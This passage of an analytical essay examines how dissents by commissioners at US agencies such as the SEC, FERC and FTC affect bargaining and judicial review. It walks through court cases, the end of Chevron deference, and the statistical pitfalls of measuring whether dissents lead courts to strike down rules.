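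The chair's control of the staff weakens the second lever as well. A commissioner with a handful of aides can write a dissent, but can hardly produce the hundreds of pages of explanation that a competing major rule would need. By custom, SEC commissioners see a proposed rule thirty days before the meeting on it. At the CFTC the custom is seven days, which leaves little time to find an error in a cost estimate. Access to the staff who made the estimate also matters. According to a House committee's staff report that Feinstein and Zaring cite, the FCC under Kevin Martin barred career staff from communicating with other commissioners without the chair's approval. The Sunshine Act adds to the imbalance because it restricts private talks among commissioners but not between a chair and the staff.

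Many decisions never reach a vote, including guidance to companies and the choice of whom to investigate. In 2005, according to the same House report, the FCC's chair cut a proposed $1.3 million fine against T-Mobile to $100,000, the most the enforcement staff could handle without the other commissioners. At the SEC, commissioners usually see a settlement only after the staff have negotiated it. A former official told Phillips that commissioners then face strong pressure to approve, because a refusal would frustrate months of work and upset the defendant's expectations. Commissioners can't withhold their votes on a decision that isn't put to a vote, and they may not know enough about it to object in public.

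Congress did not plan for chairs to dominate policy. When it created the Interstate Commerce Commission, it let the members elect their own chair, whose only special authority was over expenses. Each commissioner later supervised one or more of the agency's thirteen bureaus. In 1949, the Hoover Commission, a government review led by former President Herbert Hoover, called administration by committee inefficient and recommended giving chairs administrative duties. President Truman began making this change at many agencies in 1950.

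Putting the staff under the chair mattered more once commissions began making policy mainly through general rules rather than individual cases, as many did by the end of the 1960s. A commissioner could write an opinion in a case with little help but needed the staff to write a rule.

### Commissioners who leave sooner

The effect of a threat to dissent also depends on how long the commissioner will remain in office. A commissioner with several years left can trade support on one rule for a concession on the next, and colleagues learn which of that commissioner's objections to take seriously. Members who are about to leave have less to offer and may be gone before the final vote on a proposal they helped shape.

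Feinstein and Zaring found that ordinary members' average tenure fell by about two years, a decline spread over every decade from the 1980s to the 2010s. Chairs' tenure showed no similar decline. Feinstein and Zaring say shorter service leaves ordinary members with less expertise and shifts more power to the chair. They also expect it to encourage short-term thinking and to make members less inclined to change policy through rulemaking, which is slow.

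Phillips blames strong chairs for the early departures more firmly than Feinstein and Zaring do, but the dates fit only loosely. Chairs gained most of their formal powers in the 1950s and early 1960s, and rulemaking had overtaken individual cases at many commissions by 1970, but tenure still averaged six years in the 1980s. Party polarization, which Feinstein and Zaring also describe, fits the later decline better. Polarization would weaken the minority's position even if nobody left early, because a majority that votes as a bloc doesn't need the minority's votes.

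## How courts use a dissent

A dissent threatens the majority partly because judges may read it. Many challenges to commission rules go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, whose judges have often mentioned dissents without giving them much weight. Jacobs found opinions that merely recorded a dissent in the history of the case, and others in which the judges were unhappy with the commission majority's reasoning but ruled for it anyway. In 1977, the D.C. Circuit called the Federal Power Commission's reply to a dissenting member weak but still upheld the decision. From 2005, however, the court ruled against several commission majorities partly because they had ignored or dismissed their colleagues' dissents.

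### The mutual-fund rule

A mutual fund's board usually hires an outside company, the adviser, to run the fund, and the adviser may profit from deals that cost the fund's shareholders money. A 1940 law bans many of those deals, but SEC rules exempt funds that meet certain conditions. In 2004, after scandals over improper trading in fund shares, the SEC added conditions to ten of the exemptions. The commissioners unanimously approved three of these and split 3–2 on two. One of the two required independent directors to make up at least 75 percent of a fund's board, and the other required an independent chair.

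William Donaldson, the Republican chair, sided with the Democratic commissioners, according to Investment Executive's *Court blocks SEC mutual fund rule*. The other two Republicans, Cynthia Glassman and Paul Atkins, dissented. They wrote that the majority had not seriously considered the cost of the 75 percent condition and had not considered alternatives to the independent chair. They suggested requiring each fund to disclose prominently whether its chair was independent, so that investors could choose for themselves.

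The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2005), the D.C. Circuit accepted most of the majority's case, holding that the SEC had authority to impose both conditions and good enough reasons to think they would prevent abuses. But a statute also required the SEC to consider the rule's effect on efficiency, competition and capital formation. The majority had declined to estimate what extra staff for an independent chair would cost, saying it had no reliable basis for doing so. The judges said the SEC could readily have estimated the cost to a single fund.

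The judges also faulted the SEC for not considering disclosure. Under *State Farm*, an agency need not discuss every option that somebody could imagine, but the judges found this one serious enough to deserve attention, partly because two dissenting commissioners had proposed it. The SEC also used disclosure routinely, and several public comments had suggested leaving the choice of chair to the market. The SEC's lawyers argued that Congress had rejected reliance on disclosure alone in the 1940 law. The judges found this true but irrelevant, since the law also used disclosure heavily, and they wanted the commission itself to weigh the option. They sent the two conditions back to the SEC without vacating them.

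### Eight days later

The court ruled on June 21, 2005. Donaldson was due to leave on June 30, after which the remaining four commissioners would be evenly divided. At a previously scheduled meeting on June 29, the majority voted to keep both conditions unchanged.

This time the commission answered the dissenters. It argued that a fund's managers have their main loyalties and financial interests elsewhere, and that telling investors about the conflict would not stop self-dealing. It also supplied the missing estimates of what it would cost to pay the additional independent directors, which ranged from $4,779 a year per fund in large groups to $37,500 where a board oversaw only one fund.

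Glassman attacked the "rush to respond" in *Dissent of Commissioner Cyntha A. Glassman* (2005). Atkins focused on the majority's procedure. According to Eugene Scalia's summary in *The Impact of Agency Commissioners' Dissents* (2022), Atkins said that the chair and two other commissioners were overseas that week, the staff were moving to a new headquarters, and the majority bypassed ordinary procedures to vote before it lost its third member. Scalia is not a neutral source, since he argued the Chamber's side in court. Commissioner Roel Campos defended the vote in a statement published by the SEC, stressing that the judges had upheld the SEC's authority and approved its reasons.

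The Chamber sued again and won again on a different point. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2006), the D.C. Circuit objected that the commission's majority had taken its basic cost assumptions from a private firm's bulletins without letting the public comment on them. The court did not rule on whether the cost estimates were wrong or on the majority's answer on disclosure.

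The dissents mattered less to this ruling than Scalia's account suggests. The judges cited Atkins mainly for facts, such as the growing number of funds that had already adopted the conditions and could have reported their actual cost. The SEC's lawyers tried to use the original 2004 dissent against the Chamber. They argued that opponents should have known about the survey behind the bulletins because the dissenters had cited a news article about an earlier version of it. The judges rejected that argument. They also refused to treat Donaldson's departure as an emergency that excused the SEC from taking comments, since commissions often change members during a rulemaking.

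The judges vacated both conditions but held back their order for 90 days so that the SEC could reopen the record. The conditions never took effect. Neither ruling declared an independent chair unlawful or unwise, and a majority with another year in office might have repaired the rule. The dissenters benefited because the majority had only eight days to do so.

### The duty to answer

A dispute over gas pipelines led the court to address what a majority owes its dissenters. Pipelines use some gas to run their equipment, and their customers pay for it by giving up a percentage of what they ship. FERC found that in 2005 pipelines kept gas worth $711 million more than what they used or lost. In 2008, it required them to report more about this gas so that customers could challenge unfair rates. The American Gas Association, which represents gas utilities, wanted the figures broken down by function,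 such as transport and storage. The majority refused, mainly because of the burden on pipelines.

Commissioner Jon Wellinghoff dissented. He wrote that unless the new figures were broken down, customers could not match a pipeline's fuel revenue with its costs or tell whether they were subsidizing other customers who had negotiated discounts. He added that pipelines already kept the data, so the only extra work would be entering it on a form.

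In *American Gas Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that a majority need not agree with a dissenting commissioner but must at least "acknowledge and consider" reasonable arguments. FERC's majority had replied to Commissioner Wellinghoff's dissent in general terms, saying that it had balanced the benefits and burdens. At oral argument, FERC's own lawyer conceded that it had not addressed his points about matching costs and about the existing data. The court told FERC, which Wellinghoff by then chaired, that it could reach the same result again if it dealt with his concerns.

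The judges relied on the 2005 mutual-fund decision, in which the dissent had helped to show that the SEC had overlooked a serious alternative. They went further and checked whether FERC had replied to each of a dissenter's arguments. Unlike the Chamber, which had wanted looser rules for mutual funds, the gas utilities were asking FERC to demand more from pipelines, so the duty to reply also helped people who wanted stricter regulation.

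### A reply the judges found inadequate

Four years later, FERC lost a case in which the majority had replied to the dissent. The rule concerned demand response, in which customers are paid to use less electricity when it is expensive to produce. It required wholesale market operators to pay these customers the full wholesale price, the same as a power plant would get, whenever doing so would lower costs for wholesale buyers.

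Commissioner Philip Moeller supported demand response but thought this payment too high. Suppose the wholesale price is $100 per megawatt-hour and a factory normally pays $60 for its power. If the factory cuts its use by one megawatt-hour, it receives $100 and saves $60. Opponents of the rule wanted the operator to pay it $40, so that its total gain would be $100. The majority answered that saving a megawatt-hour helps balance the grid as much as generating one, and so should earn the same price.

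In the D.C. Circuit's *Electric Power Supply Association v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), two of the three judges vacated the rule, mainly because Congress had left retail electricity to the states. They added that the rule would have failed anyway because FERC had not properly engaged with Moeller's "reasonable (and persuasive)" arguments. They cited the 2010 gas decision and one from 1988, in which the court had told FERC to confront the questions that a dissenting commissioner raised. The commission's majority had replied to Moeller, which it had not done with Wellinghoff, but the two judges thought the reply was a bad one, since power plants have to pay for fuel and customers who switch off machines do not. The third judge, Harry Edwards, thought FERC had explained its choice adequately.

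In January 2016, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision by a vote of 6–2. It ruled for FERC on both questions the Justice Department had raised in its brief for the agency, which were whether FERC had authority to issue the rule and whether the rule was arbitrary. Jacobs therefore errs in a footnote that describes the reversal as "on other grounds", which would leave the finding about Moeller's dissent intact. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that FERC had explained its decision in detail and responded at length to the complaint about double payment. FERC had reasoned that markets pay generators for the value of their service regardless of their costs or tax credits, so it could treat customers the same way. It had also noted that retail prices vary from place to place, which would make them awkward to subtract.

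Kagan acknowledged the force of the argument against FERC and did not say that FERC had made the better choice. Her discussion of arbitrariness never mentioned Moeller or a duty to answer dissenters. She quoted him only to support FERC, citing his statement that nobody questioned the benefits of demand response. The 2010 duty therefore survives, but a majority can meet it with a reasoned reply even if judges don't find the reply convincing.

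The duty applies only to final decisions, not proposals, and the D.C. Circuit's rulings do not bind other appeals courts. Challengers can often choose where to sue. The Investment Company Act of 1940, for example, which regulates mutual funds, lets people sue in the D.C. Circuit or in the circuit where they live or do business.

### What a dissent gives a challenger

Scalia, writing for other litigators, lists several ways a dissent can help defeat a rule. Opponents can more easily argue that an agency overlooked an important aspect of the problem if a commissioner stressed it. A dissent can point out contradictions in the majority's reasoning, propose a less burdensome alternative, draw the judges' attention to evidence in the record and make a legal argument look more reasonable. It also weakens the impression of expertise that makes judges hesitate to second-guess an agency, because it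 shows that some of the experts disagree. A dissenting commissioner can report failures in the internal process that outsiders can't see.

In the mutual-fund, pipeline and electricity cases, outsiders had already raised much the same objections as the dissenters. The dissents made those objections more prominent, but the litigants did not need a commissioner to think of them. A dissenter's inside knowledge is harder to replace. The Chamber could have complained about an eight-day turnaround without a dissent, but it could not see as well as a commissioner how the majority had handled the draft. When a single administrator issues a rule, the rule's opponents have no fellow commissioner to tell them such things in public.

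A dissent can also help a commission in court by showing judges that the majority heard the other side, provided the majority answered it. Jacobs cites a 1957 case in which the D.C. Circuit treated a vigorous dissent by two members of the Federal Power Commission as a sign that the commission had examined the matter closely.

*Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) shows how hard it is to tell what a dissent contributed. The SEC had voted to make it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors. Commissioner Kathleen Casey, one of the two dissenters, said the majority had acted without empirical data or sound analysis. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule because the SEC had not adequately assessed its economic effects. The judges wrote that the majority had framed the costs and benefits inconsistently, had not supported its predictions and had not responded to substantial problems commenters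 had raised. They also noted that the dissenters had faulted the rule on theoretical and empirical grounds.

In *Regulatory Dissent and Judicial Review*, the law student Luke Roniger reads this as the court taking the dissenters' side in a policy dispute. The judges' criticisms do resemble Casey's. But the court also faulted the SEC for its answers to commenters, so the dissent may have persuaded the judges, or it may only have made points the challengers would have argued anyway.

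### Whether courts hand the losers a win

Roniger's wider objection is that judges who adopt a dissenter's view rubber-stamp the position that lost the vote. He compares commissioners writing a rule to legislators and argues that the majority should prevail when they disagree about policy. In his view, a court that revives the minority's position is making policy itself. He also thinks this harms the commission, because commissioners who expect a court's help gain more by writing a dissent for the judges than by compromising. The result would be worse rules and more litigation, with dissents showing opponents how to challenge the rules.

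He says at one point that courts should not rely *solely* on a dissent to reject a rule, and later that they should not be allowed to use one for that purpose at all. The milder principle is hard to dispute, but the decisions he discusses don't clearly violate it. For example, he suggests that the dissenters' doubts were enough to defeat the SEC's hedge fund rule in *Goldstein v. SEC* (2006), but he bases this on one remark by the judges, who had also rejected the SEC's reading of the word "client" in the statute. The stronger principle would require judges to disregard a sound argument because a commissioner made it, even though they would consider the same argument from a trade association.

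His claim about compromise depends on how the members bargain. In the earlier example, the chair wants a rule of 10 on a scale of strictness, and the two minority members, Adams and Baker, want 4 and 2. Current law is 0, and it stays in place if a court vacates the rule. Suppose the chance of that is 20 percent if nobody dissents. The table shows how far each member can expect the outcome to be from what they want, so lower numbers are better. In the middle column, a dissent doubles the chance that the court vacates the rule to 40 percent.

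| Member | Rule of 10, dissent has no effect in court | Rule of 10, dissent doubles the risk | Rule of 8, no dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair (wants 10) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Adams (wants 4) | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Baker (wants 2) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

If judges ignore dissents, the chair has no reason to offer 8, because she does better by passing her own rule and letting the others dissent. Once a dissent doubles the risk that a court strikes down the rule, all three prefer a rule of 8 with no dissent. Judges' attention to dissents then makes a compromise possible, contrary to Roniger's prediction. But if a dissent made defeat in court certain, Baker would dissent from any rule above 4. Two of the five members would then have more say over the rule than the other three, which is the outcome Roniger fears. His objection is therefore stronger the more reliably a dissent leads courts to strike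 down a rule.

The example also assumes that Adams and Baker can promise silence and that their silence lowers the risk. Both assumptions may be wrong, because commissioners may want to be seen opposing the rule and a trade association can make the same arguments in its comments. Roniger also emphasizes that the Sunshine Act makes private bargaining awkward. His case is therefore stronger at a commission whose members have already stopped negotiating.

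Jacobs defends the court's approach, which she calls "deliberation-forcing", because majorities need only consider and respond to a dissent, not agree with it. Agencies already have to do the same for significant public comments. If the majority can lose its rule by leaving a dissent unanswered, the chair has a reason to learn about a colleague's objections early and deal with them. Staff members told Jacobs that after these decisions agencies were giving commissioners more opportunity to circulate separate statements and reply to them. Their accounts are the most direct evidence that the duty affects behavior, though they are anonymous and don't show that the replies improved any rules.

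She admits several difficulties. The court excuses majorities from answering frivolous points but has not explained which points are frivolous, so cautious agencies may answer everything. This could slow the FCC, where members dissent often and at length. Because FERC's dissenters write after the vote, the majority there has little time to respond. The duty to answer dissents also gives members more reason to write them, as Roniger fears.

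Jacobs's defense of requiring a majority to respond to a dissent is strongest when the majority has time to try again. FERC could have kept its pipeline forms unchanged by writing a better explanation. The SEC lost its rule in 2005 when it had to explain itself again, because the commissioner who supplied the third vote was about to leave. Commissioners now serve for less time in practice, and litigation often takes years, so a requirement only to respond can affect the outcome more than Jacobs suggests.

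### Dissents about what a statute means

Many dissenters argue instead that Congress never gave the commission the power it is using. From 1984 to 2024, courts handled such arguments under *Chevron*, a Supreme Court decision that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A dissenter who offered a better reading could still lose, because the majority's reading only had to be reasonable.

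Under *Chevron*, a dissent could even help the majority, because a judge might conclude from disagreement among a commission's experts that a phrase was ambiguous and defer to the reading that won the vote. Jacobs considered a presumption of this kind, and also proposed that judges defer only if the majority had considered the dissenter's reading and the reasons for it. Her example was a 2006 FERC rule on power lines. A statute let FERC step in when a state had "withheld approval for more than 1 year", and the majority took this to include states that had refused permission outright. Commissioner Suedeen Kelly dissented, arguing that the plain words did not cover a refusal. In 2009, a federal appeals court agreed with her reading, but mentioned her dissent only in the history of the case. Jacobs would have had the court rule instead that FERC had not considered Kelly's argument enough.

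The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they may not defer to an agency just because the words are ambiguous. A dissenter now has to persuade them only that the minority's reading is better. Showing that the statute is unclear no longer helps the majority. Jacobs's proposal also loses most of its purpose, since the majority can't earn deference by replying to the dissent. Part of Scalia's advice is out of date for the same reason. He wrote in 2022 that a dissent could help a litigant show that the majority should have considered another reasonable reading.

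Under *Skidmore*, an older decision, judges may still give weight to an agency's view if it is persuasive. They look at how carefully the agency reasoned and whether it has been consistent. A commissioner is well placed to show that the majority's reading is new or that the agency rejected it before, so a dissent can reduce the weight judges give that reading. A unanimous reading that the agency has held for decades would be much harder to attack.

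The change can also make a loss in court harder to undo. A majority that loses because it failed to answer a dissent can explain itself and adopt the same rule again. If the judges decide that the statute doesn't allow the rule, a better explanation won't help, and the commission must win on appeal or wait for Congress to change the law. A dissenter who wants a rule gone for good therefore has more reason to argue about legal authority than about costs or alternatives, though a dissent about authority is less likely to improve the rule.

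After *Loper Bright*, a commission's majority must still answer a dissent when Congress has left the decision to the commission. For example, the law requires wholesale electricity rates to be "just and reasonable", and Congress left FERC to decide which rates meet that standard. Judges still ask whether FERC stayed within its authority and explained its decision, so if Moeller dissented today over how much to pay for demand response, the majority would have to answer him.

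## Whether a dissent makes defeat in court more likely

Judges who cite a dissent when they strike down a rule might have struck it down anyway, since contentious rules attract both dissents and lawsuits. In October 2024, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, a Republican in the FTC's minority, warned that a court might strike down the agency's new "click-to-cancel" rule. The Eighth Circuit vacated the rule less than nine months later, in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), but because of a mistake by the agency that she had not mentioned.

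### The click-to-cancel rule

The rule covered "negative option" sales, in which a seller treats a customer's silence as consent to be charged, as when a free trial turns into a paid subscription. Since 1973, the FTC had regulated only one kind, plans such as book-of-the-month clubs that announce each shipment in advance. In 2019, it asked the public how to modernize that rule and received 17 comments. In 2023, under Lina Khan, a Democrat, it proposed a rule for every kind of negative option in every medium and received about 16,000. Slaughter (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, credited those comments with narrowing and improving the rule.

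The majority adopted the final version 3–2. Sellers had to make canceling at least as easy as signing up, and could face civil penalties for misrepresenting any material fact about the product, even one unrelated to the subscription.

For rules like this one, the FTC Act requires the agency to publish a preliminary analysis of any amendment that would affect the economy by $100 million a year or more. The analysis must compare the amendment's costs and benefits with those of the alternatives, and the public must be able to comment on it. In its 2023 proposal, the FTC estimated the effect at less than $100 million, so it prepared no such analysis.

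In April 2024, an administrative law judge, who holds hearings for the agency, found that the estimate was too low. The FTC thought that 106,000 businesses used negative options. Divided among them, $100 million comes to about $943 each, enough for some 23 hours of work by lawyers and web developers at the lowest rates. The judge thought it unrealistic that businesses could comply for so little. The FTC's assumption that most sellers already complied was also hard to reconcile with its claim that abuses were widespread.

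The majority accepted her finding but never published the preliminary analysis. It issued only a final analysis, together with the finished rule.

### What Holyoak objected to

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) argued that the commission had broken the FTC Act's procedures in three other ways. She wrote that the 2019 notice had not mentioned a general ban on misrepresentation, so the public could not suggest alternatives to it. She also argued that the rule did not define the banned conduct specifically enough, and that the FTC had not shown that the conduct was prevalent across the whole economy. She complained that she had only a few weeks to review the draft, and accused Khan of hurrying to fulfill a campaign pledge by Kamala Harris before the November election.

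She never mentioned the $100 million threshold or the missing analysis. She did criticize the final analysis because its upper estimate of the rule's benefits rested partly on complaints from 25 gym members. That criticism could not have won the case, because the FTC Act forbids judges to review the quality of such an analysis and lets them set a rule aside because of the analysis only if the agency failed entirely to prepare one.

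### What the judges did with her dissent

The three Eighth Circuit judges vacated the whole rule because the FTC had skipped the preliminary analysis. They did not decide whether the rule was specific enough or the abuses prevalent enough. They remarked, as background, that the FTC was trying to bring its general ban on deception into a narrower rulemaking power, which is close to what Holyoak had argued.

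Her dissent mattered later, when the judges considered whether the FTC's error was harmless, since judges don't overturn a rule for a harmless error. The FTC said it was harmless because its lowest estimate of the benefits was seven times its highest estimate of the costs. The judges replied that the challengers had lost a real chance to argue for alternatives. They were uncertain how the FTC would have responded to those arguments, especially after "a closely divided Commission vote that elicited a lengthy dissenting statement."

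Courts don't openly say that they respect a bipartisan decision more than a party-line one, as Public Knowledge observes, but the Eighth Circuit came close. It inferred from the 3–2 vote that another round of comments might have changed the outcome. That is reasonable if some member of the majority was open to persuasion, since the rule would have failed if one of the three had changed sides. But a close party-line vote can still be settled in advance, and Holyoak wrote in her dissent that this one was, calling it "risible" to suggest otherwise. If she was right, another round of comments would have changed nothing and the error was harmless, so her dissent undercuts the conclusion that the judges used it to support.

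The judges probably didn't need the dissent. Challengers have only a light burden to show that a missed chance to comment harmed them. The judges also relied on a January 2025 decision by the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, which vacated an FTC rule on car dealers because the agency had skipped a required early notice. The dealers won even though they had used every chance to comment that they were given. The dissent was already public when the Eighth Circuit earlier refused to suspend the click-to-cancel rule during the case.

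The challengers didn't depend on Holyoak for their other arguments either. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF) had joined a comment by Berin Szóka of the think tank TechFreedom arguing that the FTC was not following the required procedures. WLF's *In re Negative Option Rule* describes Holyoak as agreeing with that comment. Commissioner Christine Wilson, dissenting from the proposal in 2023, had also objected that the 2019 notice never raised general misrepresentation. Holyoak's dissent was most useful as publicity. On the day of the vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *FTC Subscription Rule Abandons Consumer Protection, Renews Concerns About Agency Overreach* (2024) pointed to the objections of the FTC's own commissioners. The Chamber was soon among those suing.

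### Starting the rule again

The FTC's lawyers were still defending the rule in June 2025, when Andrew Ferguson, the other dissenter, was chair. After the defeat, the 1973 rule came back into force. The judges had objected only to the procedure, so the agency could try again. That December it invited comments on a petition from two advocacy groups to restart the rule (Subscription Insider, *FTC Invites Public Comment on Petition to Restart Vacated Negative Option Rule*, 2025).

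In March 2026, the commission restarted the rulemaking with a new advance notice, asking whether to revive parts of the vacated rule, according to *FTC Seeks Comment on Updates to Negative Option Marketing Rule* (2026), a law firm's alert. The notice covers many of the same themes as Khan's rule, and any new version is probably years away, according to ZwillGen's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026).

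Meanwhile, the FTC brings cases under a 2010 law that already requires online subscriptions to have clear terms, consent and a simple way to cancel. In January 2026, it accused JustAnswer, a question-and-answer site, of advertising access for $1 to $5 and then charging up to $125 a month, according to *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026).

### Other rules that passed 3–2

The FTC's ban on non-compete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival, is more consistent with the idea that dissents influence courts. *Why Dissenting Statements by FTC Commissioners Matter*, an article by the law firm Kelley Drye, quotes Ferguson calling the ban "by far the most extraordinary assertion of authority in the Commission's history". Holyoak wrote that Congress had not authorized the ban and that it would probably fail in court. In August 2024, a federal judge in Dallas set it aside because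 the FTC lacked the authority to issue it.

The timing, however, weakens the case that the dissents had influence. The company that won in Dallas sued on the day of the April vote, and the commissioners' full written dissents are dated June 28. Both commissioners had spoken against the ban at the April meeting, but the plaintiffs' lawyers evidently had the argument ready by then.

The table lists these two rules with six others that the SEC and the FCC adopted by 3–2 votes. Three of the SEC rules would have required private investment funds to report their fees to investors, companies to explain why they buy back their own shares, and companies to disclose climate risks. A fourth, from 2022, repealed conditions the agency had placed in 2020 on firms that advise shareholders how to vote.

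| Rule | Dissenters' main objection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FTC click-to-cancel, 2024 | Notice too narrow, conduct undefined, prevalence unproven | Eighth Circuit vacated it for a missing analysis; FTC restarted in 2026 |
| FTC non-compete ban, 2024 | No authority from Congress | Dallas judge set it aside for lack of authority; FTC dropped its appeal in 2025 |
| SEC private funds, 2023 | No authority, and wealthy investors can protect themselves | Fifth Circuit vacated it for lack of authority in 2024 |
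| SEC share repurchases, 2023 | No proven problem to justify the cost | Fifth Circuit vacated it in 2023 because the SEC had not answered comments or supported its claimed benefits |
| SEC climate disclosure, 2024 | Existing rules already cover important risks | SEC suspended it within weeks and stopped defending it in March 2025, before any ruling on its legality |
| SEC voting advice, 2022 | No good reason to abandon the 2020 conditions | Fifth Circuit vacated the repeal; Sixth Circuit upheld it |
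| FCC data breaches, 2023 | No authority, since Congress had canceled similar rules | Sixth Circuit upheld it in 2025 |
| FCC media ownership, 2023 | Limits outdated now that broadcasters compete with online media | Eighth Circuit vacated a limit on owning top-rated TV stations in 2025 but kept most of the rest |

In the non-compete, private-fund and share-repurchase cases, the courts relied on much the same grounds as the dissenters, which the challengers had also raised in their briefs. The FCC's data-breach rule is a counterexample, since the court upheld it even though two commissioners had disputed the agency's authority.

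This table cannot be used to estimate how often split-vote rules fail in court. It contains well-known rules, and rules often become well known because they lost. It also leaves out every split-vote rule that nobody challenged.

### Why a raw failure rate misleads

Suppose several commissions adopt 1,000 rules in total, 200 controversial and 800 routine. All the numbers here are invented. Commissioners dissent from 150 of the controversial rules and 50 of the routine ones. Opponents challenge 40 percent of the controversial rules and win half of those cases. They challenge 10 percent of the routine rules and win a fifth of those cases. In this example, a dissent has no effect on the lawyers or the judges.

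| | Split vote | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial rules | 150 | 50 |
| Challenged in court | 60 | 20 |
| Struck down | 30 | 10 |
| Routine rules | 50 | 750 |
| Challenged in court | 5 | 75 |
| Struck down | 1 | 15 |
| All rules struck down | 31 of 200 (15.5%) | 25 of 800 (3.1%) |

Courts strike down split-vote rules five times as often as unanimous ones, although every rule would have had the same outcome without a dissent. Among rules that reach court, the difference is smaller, with courts striking down 48 percent of split-vote rules and 26 percent of unanimous ones. It disappears only when we compare equally controversial rules. Courts strike down half of the controversial rules they review, whether or not a commissioner dissented.

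A real dissent may also attract lawsuits. Roniger reports that lawyers at one conference advised each other that a rule with a well-reasoned and passionate dissent is a good candidate for a challenge. In 2010, two D.C. Circuit judges, David Sentelle and Brett Kavanaugh (now on the Supreme Court), told lawyers to make sure the court noticed a well-reasoned dissent.

Suppose dissents lead opponents to challenge 90 of the 150 controversial split-vote rules instead of 60. The 30 extra cases are weaker, and opponents win only six of them. Courts now strike down 36 rules instead of 30, so the dissents have caused six defeats without influencing any judge. Yet the share of challenged rules that lose falls from 50 percent to 40 percent, below the share for unanimous controversial rules. A researcher who looked only at decided cases would conclude that dissents protect rules.

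Dissents and defeats in court can also have a common cause. When the Supreme Court adopted the major questions doctrine, it gave dissenters a new objection and lower courts a new reason to strike rules down. In December 2023, Commissioner Brendan Carr objected that a proposed FCC rule on cable companies' termination fees amounted to regulating rates without legal authority, Communications Daily reported. A court that later struck down such a rule for lack of authority might be following the Supreme Court, as Carr was, rather than responding to his objection.

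Not every dissent points to a legal flaw. In November 2024, after Donald Trump won the election, Ferguson voted against changes to the FTC's telemarketing rule. He wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson Regarding the Telemarketing Sales Rule* (2024) that he did so "not because it is bad policy" but because he thought the outgoing majority should stop making rules. A judge can learn very little about the rule from such a dissent. Dissents have also become much more common at the FTC. Kelley Drye counted 19 dissenting statements from 2009 to 2013, 34 from 2014 to 2018 and 101 from 2019 to October 2024. If commissioners now dissent where they once would have gone along, a dissent today may be weaker evidence of a legal problem than one from 2010.

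### Which court hears the case

The SEC's voting-advice rule is the closest case in the table to a controlled experiment. Business groups challenged it in Texas and Tennessee, and in 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that the SEC had not justified its change of position, while the Sixth Circuit held that it had. The rule and the dissents were the same in both cases, so the different results must have come from the judges or from how the lawyers argued.

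Judges also disagreed about the non-compete ban. A month before the Dallas judge set it aside, a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to block it because she thought the FTC probably had the authority to issue it. The Dallas ruling applied nationwide, so the Pennsylvania decision did not save the ban.

According to *Rulemakings Missing Tier* (2011), opponents of many rules can choose the circuit but must go straight to its appeals court, where a single panel of three judges usually makes the only decision on whether the rule is valid. More courts consider ordinary legal disputes. For example, five appeals courts had disagreed about one question on health plans before the Supreme Court settled it in 2006.

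Congress has limited the opponents' choice of court with a lottery. If they file in several circuits within ten days after the agency issues a rule, a panel of judges picks one of those circuits at random. The click-to-cancel challengers filed in four circuits, and the lottery sent their case to the Eighth. But opponents can avoid the lottery by agreeing to file only in the circuit they prefer. The lottery also doesn't cover suits that begin in a trial court, as the non-compete case did.

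Judges' politics add to the variation, because appeals panels reviewing agencies vote along the most political lines when all the judges are appointees of one party. Opponents may take the most controversial rules to the least sympathetic judges, and those rules may also draw the most dissents. If so, a study that doesn't account for the choice of court will attribute some of the court's effect to the dissents.

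### How a study could settle it

There seems to be no published study of whether a split vote makes a commission more likely to lose in court, but several studies address related questions. *Rates of Dismissal in FTC Competition Cases* (2013) measures how often appeals courts uphold the FTC. Kapnik (2012), in *Affirming the Status Quo?*, uses the D.C. Circuit's affirmance rate to judge the quality of FCC decisions, and found no sign that the FCC did better when administrative law judges heard the evidence. Ohlhausen, in *Administrative Litigation at the FTC*, traces all 145 matters in the agency's internal litigation since January 1977, from the commission's first vote to the appeals court. Those matters would be a good starting point for a study of split votes, though they are cases against particular companies, not rules.

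The larger datasets have the selection problem. Stiglitz (2026) used language models to classify about 500,000 published appeals court and Supreme Court decisions to learn how deference doctrines affect agencies' success. Before using the data, he built a theoretical model of what can and cannot be inferred from a win rate.

A good study of dissents would start with every rule that a group of commissions adopted, including those nobody challenged. For each rule, researchers would record the vote, the estimated cost, the number of comments, any lawsuit, the court and the result. They could then compare split-vote and unanimous rules of similar cost and controversy, and use the lottery to measure how much the circuit affects the result. The comparison still wouldn't account for legal weaknesses that were visible to the commissioners but not to the researchers.

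Vacant seats could help get around that problem. When a minority commissioner dies or takes another job, fewer people are left to dissent, for a reason unrelated to the rules on the agenda. Rules issued while the seat is empty could therefore serve as a comparison group. The chair would need three votes from her own party throughout, because otherwise the vacancy might change the rules themselves, as it did in the bargaining example with Adams. The comparison would be clearest at commissions with no minority members, but those have existed mostly since 2025, and few of their rules have been through the courts.

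Researchers could also compare the arguments within a single case, which holds the rule, the lawyers and the judges constant. They would list each argument in the challengers' brief, mark the ones a dissenter had made, and see which ones the judges accepted. The click-to-cancel case would count slightly against the dissent's influence, because the winning argument was not in Holyoak's dissent. But her objections would not count as failures, because the judges had already found one sufficient ground and did not rule on them.

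Dissenters presumably pick the better arguments, so their arguments would win more often even if judges never read dissents. To correct for this, the researchers could ask lawyers who have not seen the dissents to rate the strength of each argument in advance. If arguments with the same rating won more often when a dissenting commissioner had made them, that would be good evidence that the dissent itself persuaded the judges.

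## How dissents reach Congress and later majorities

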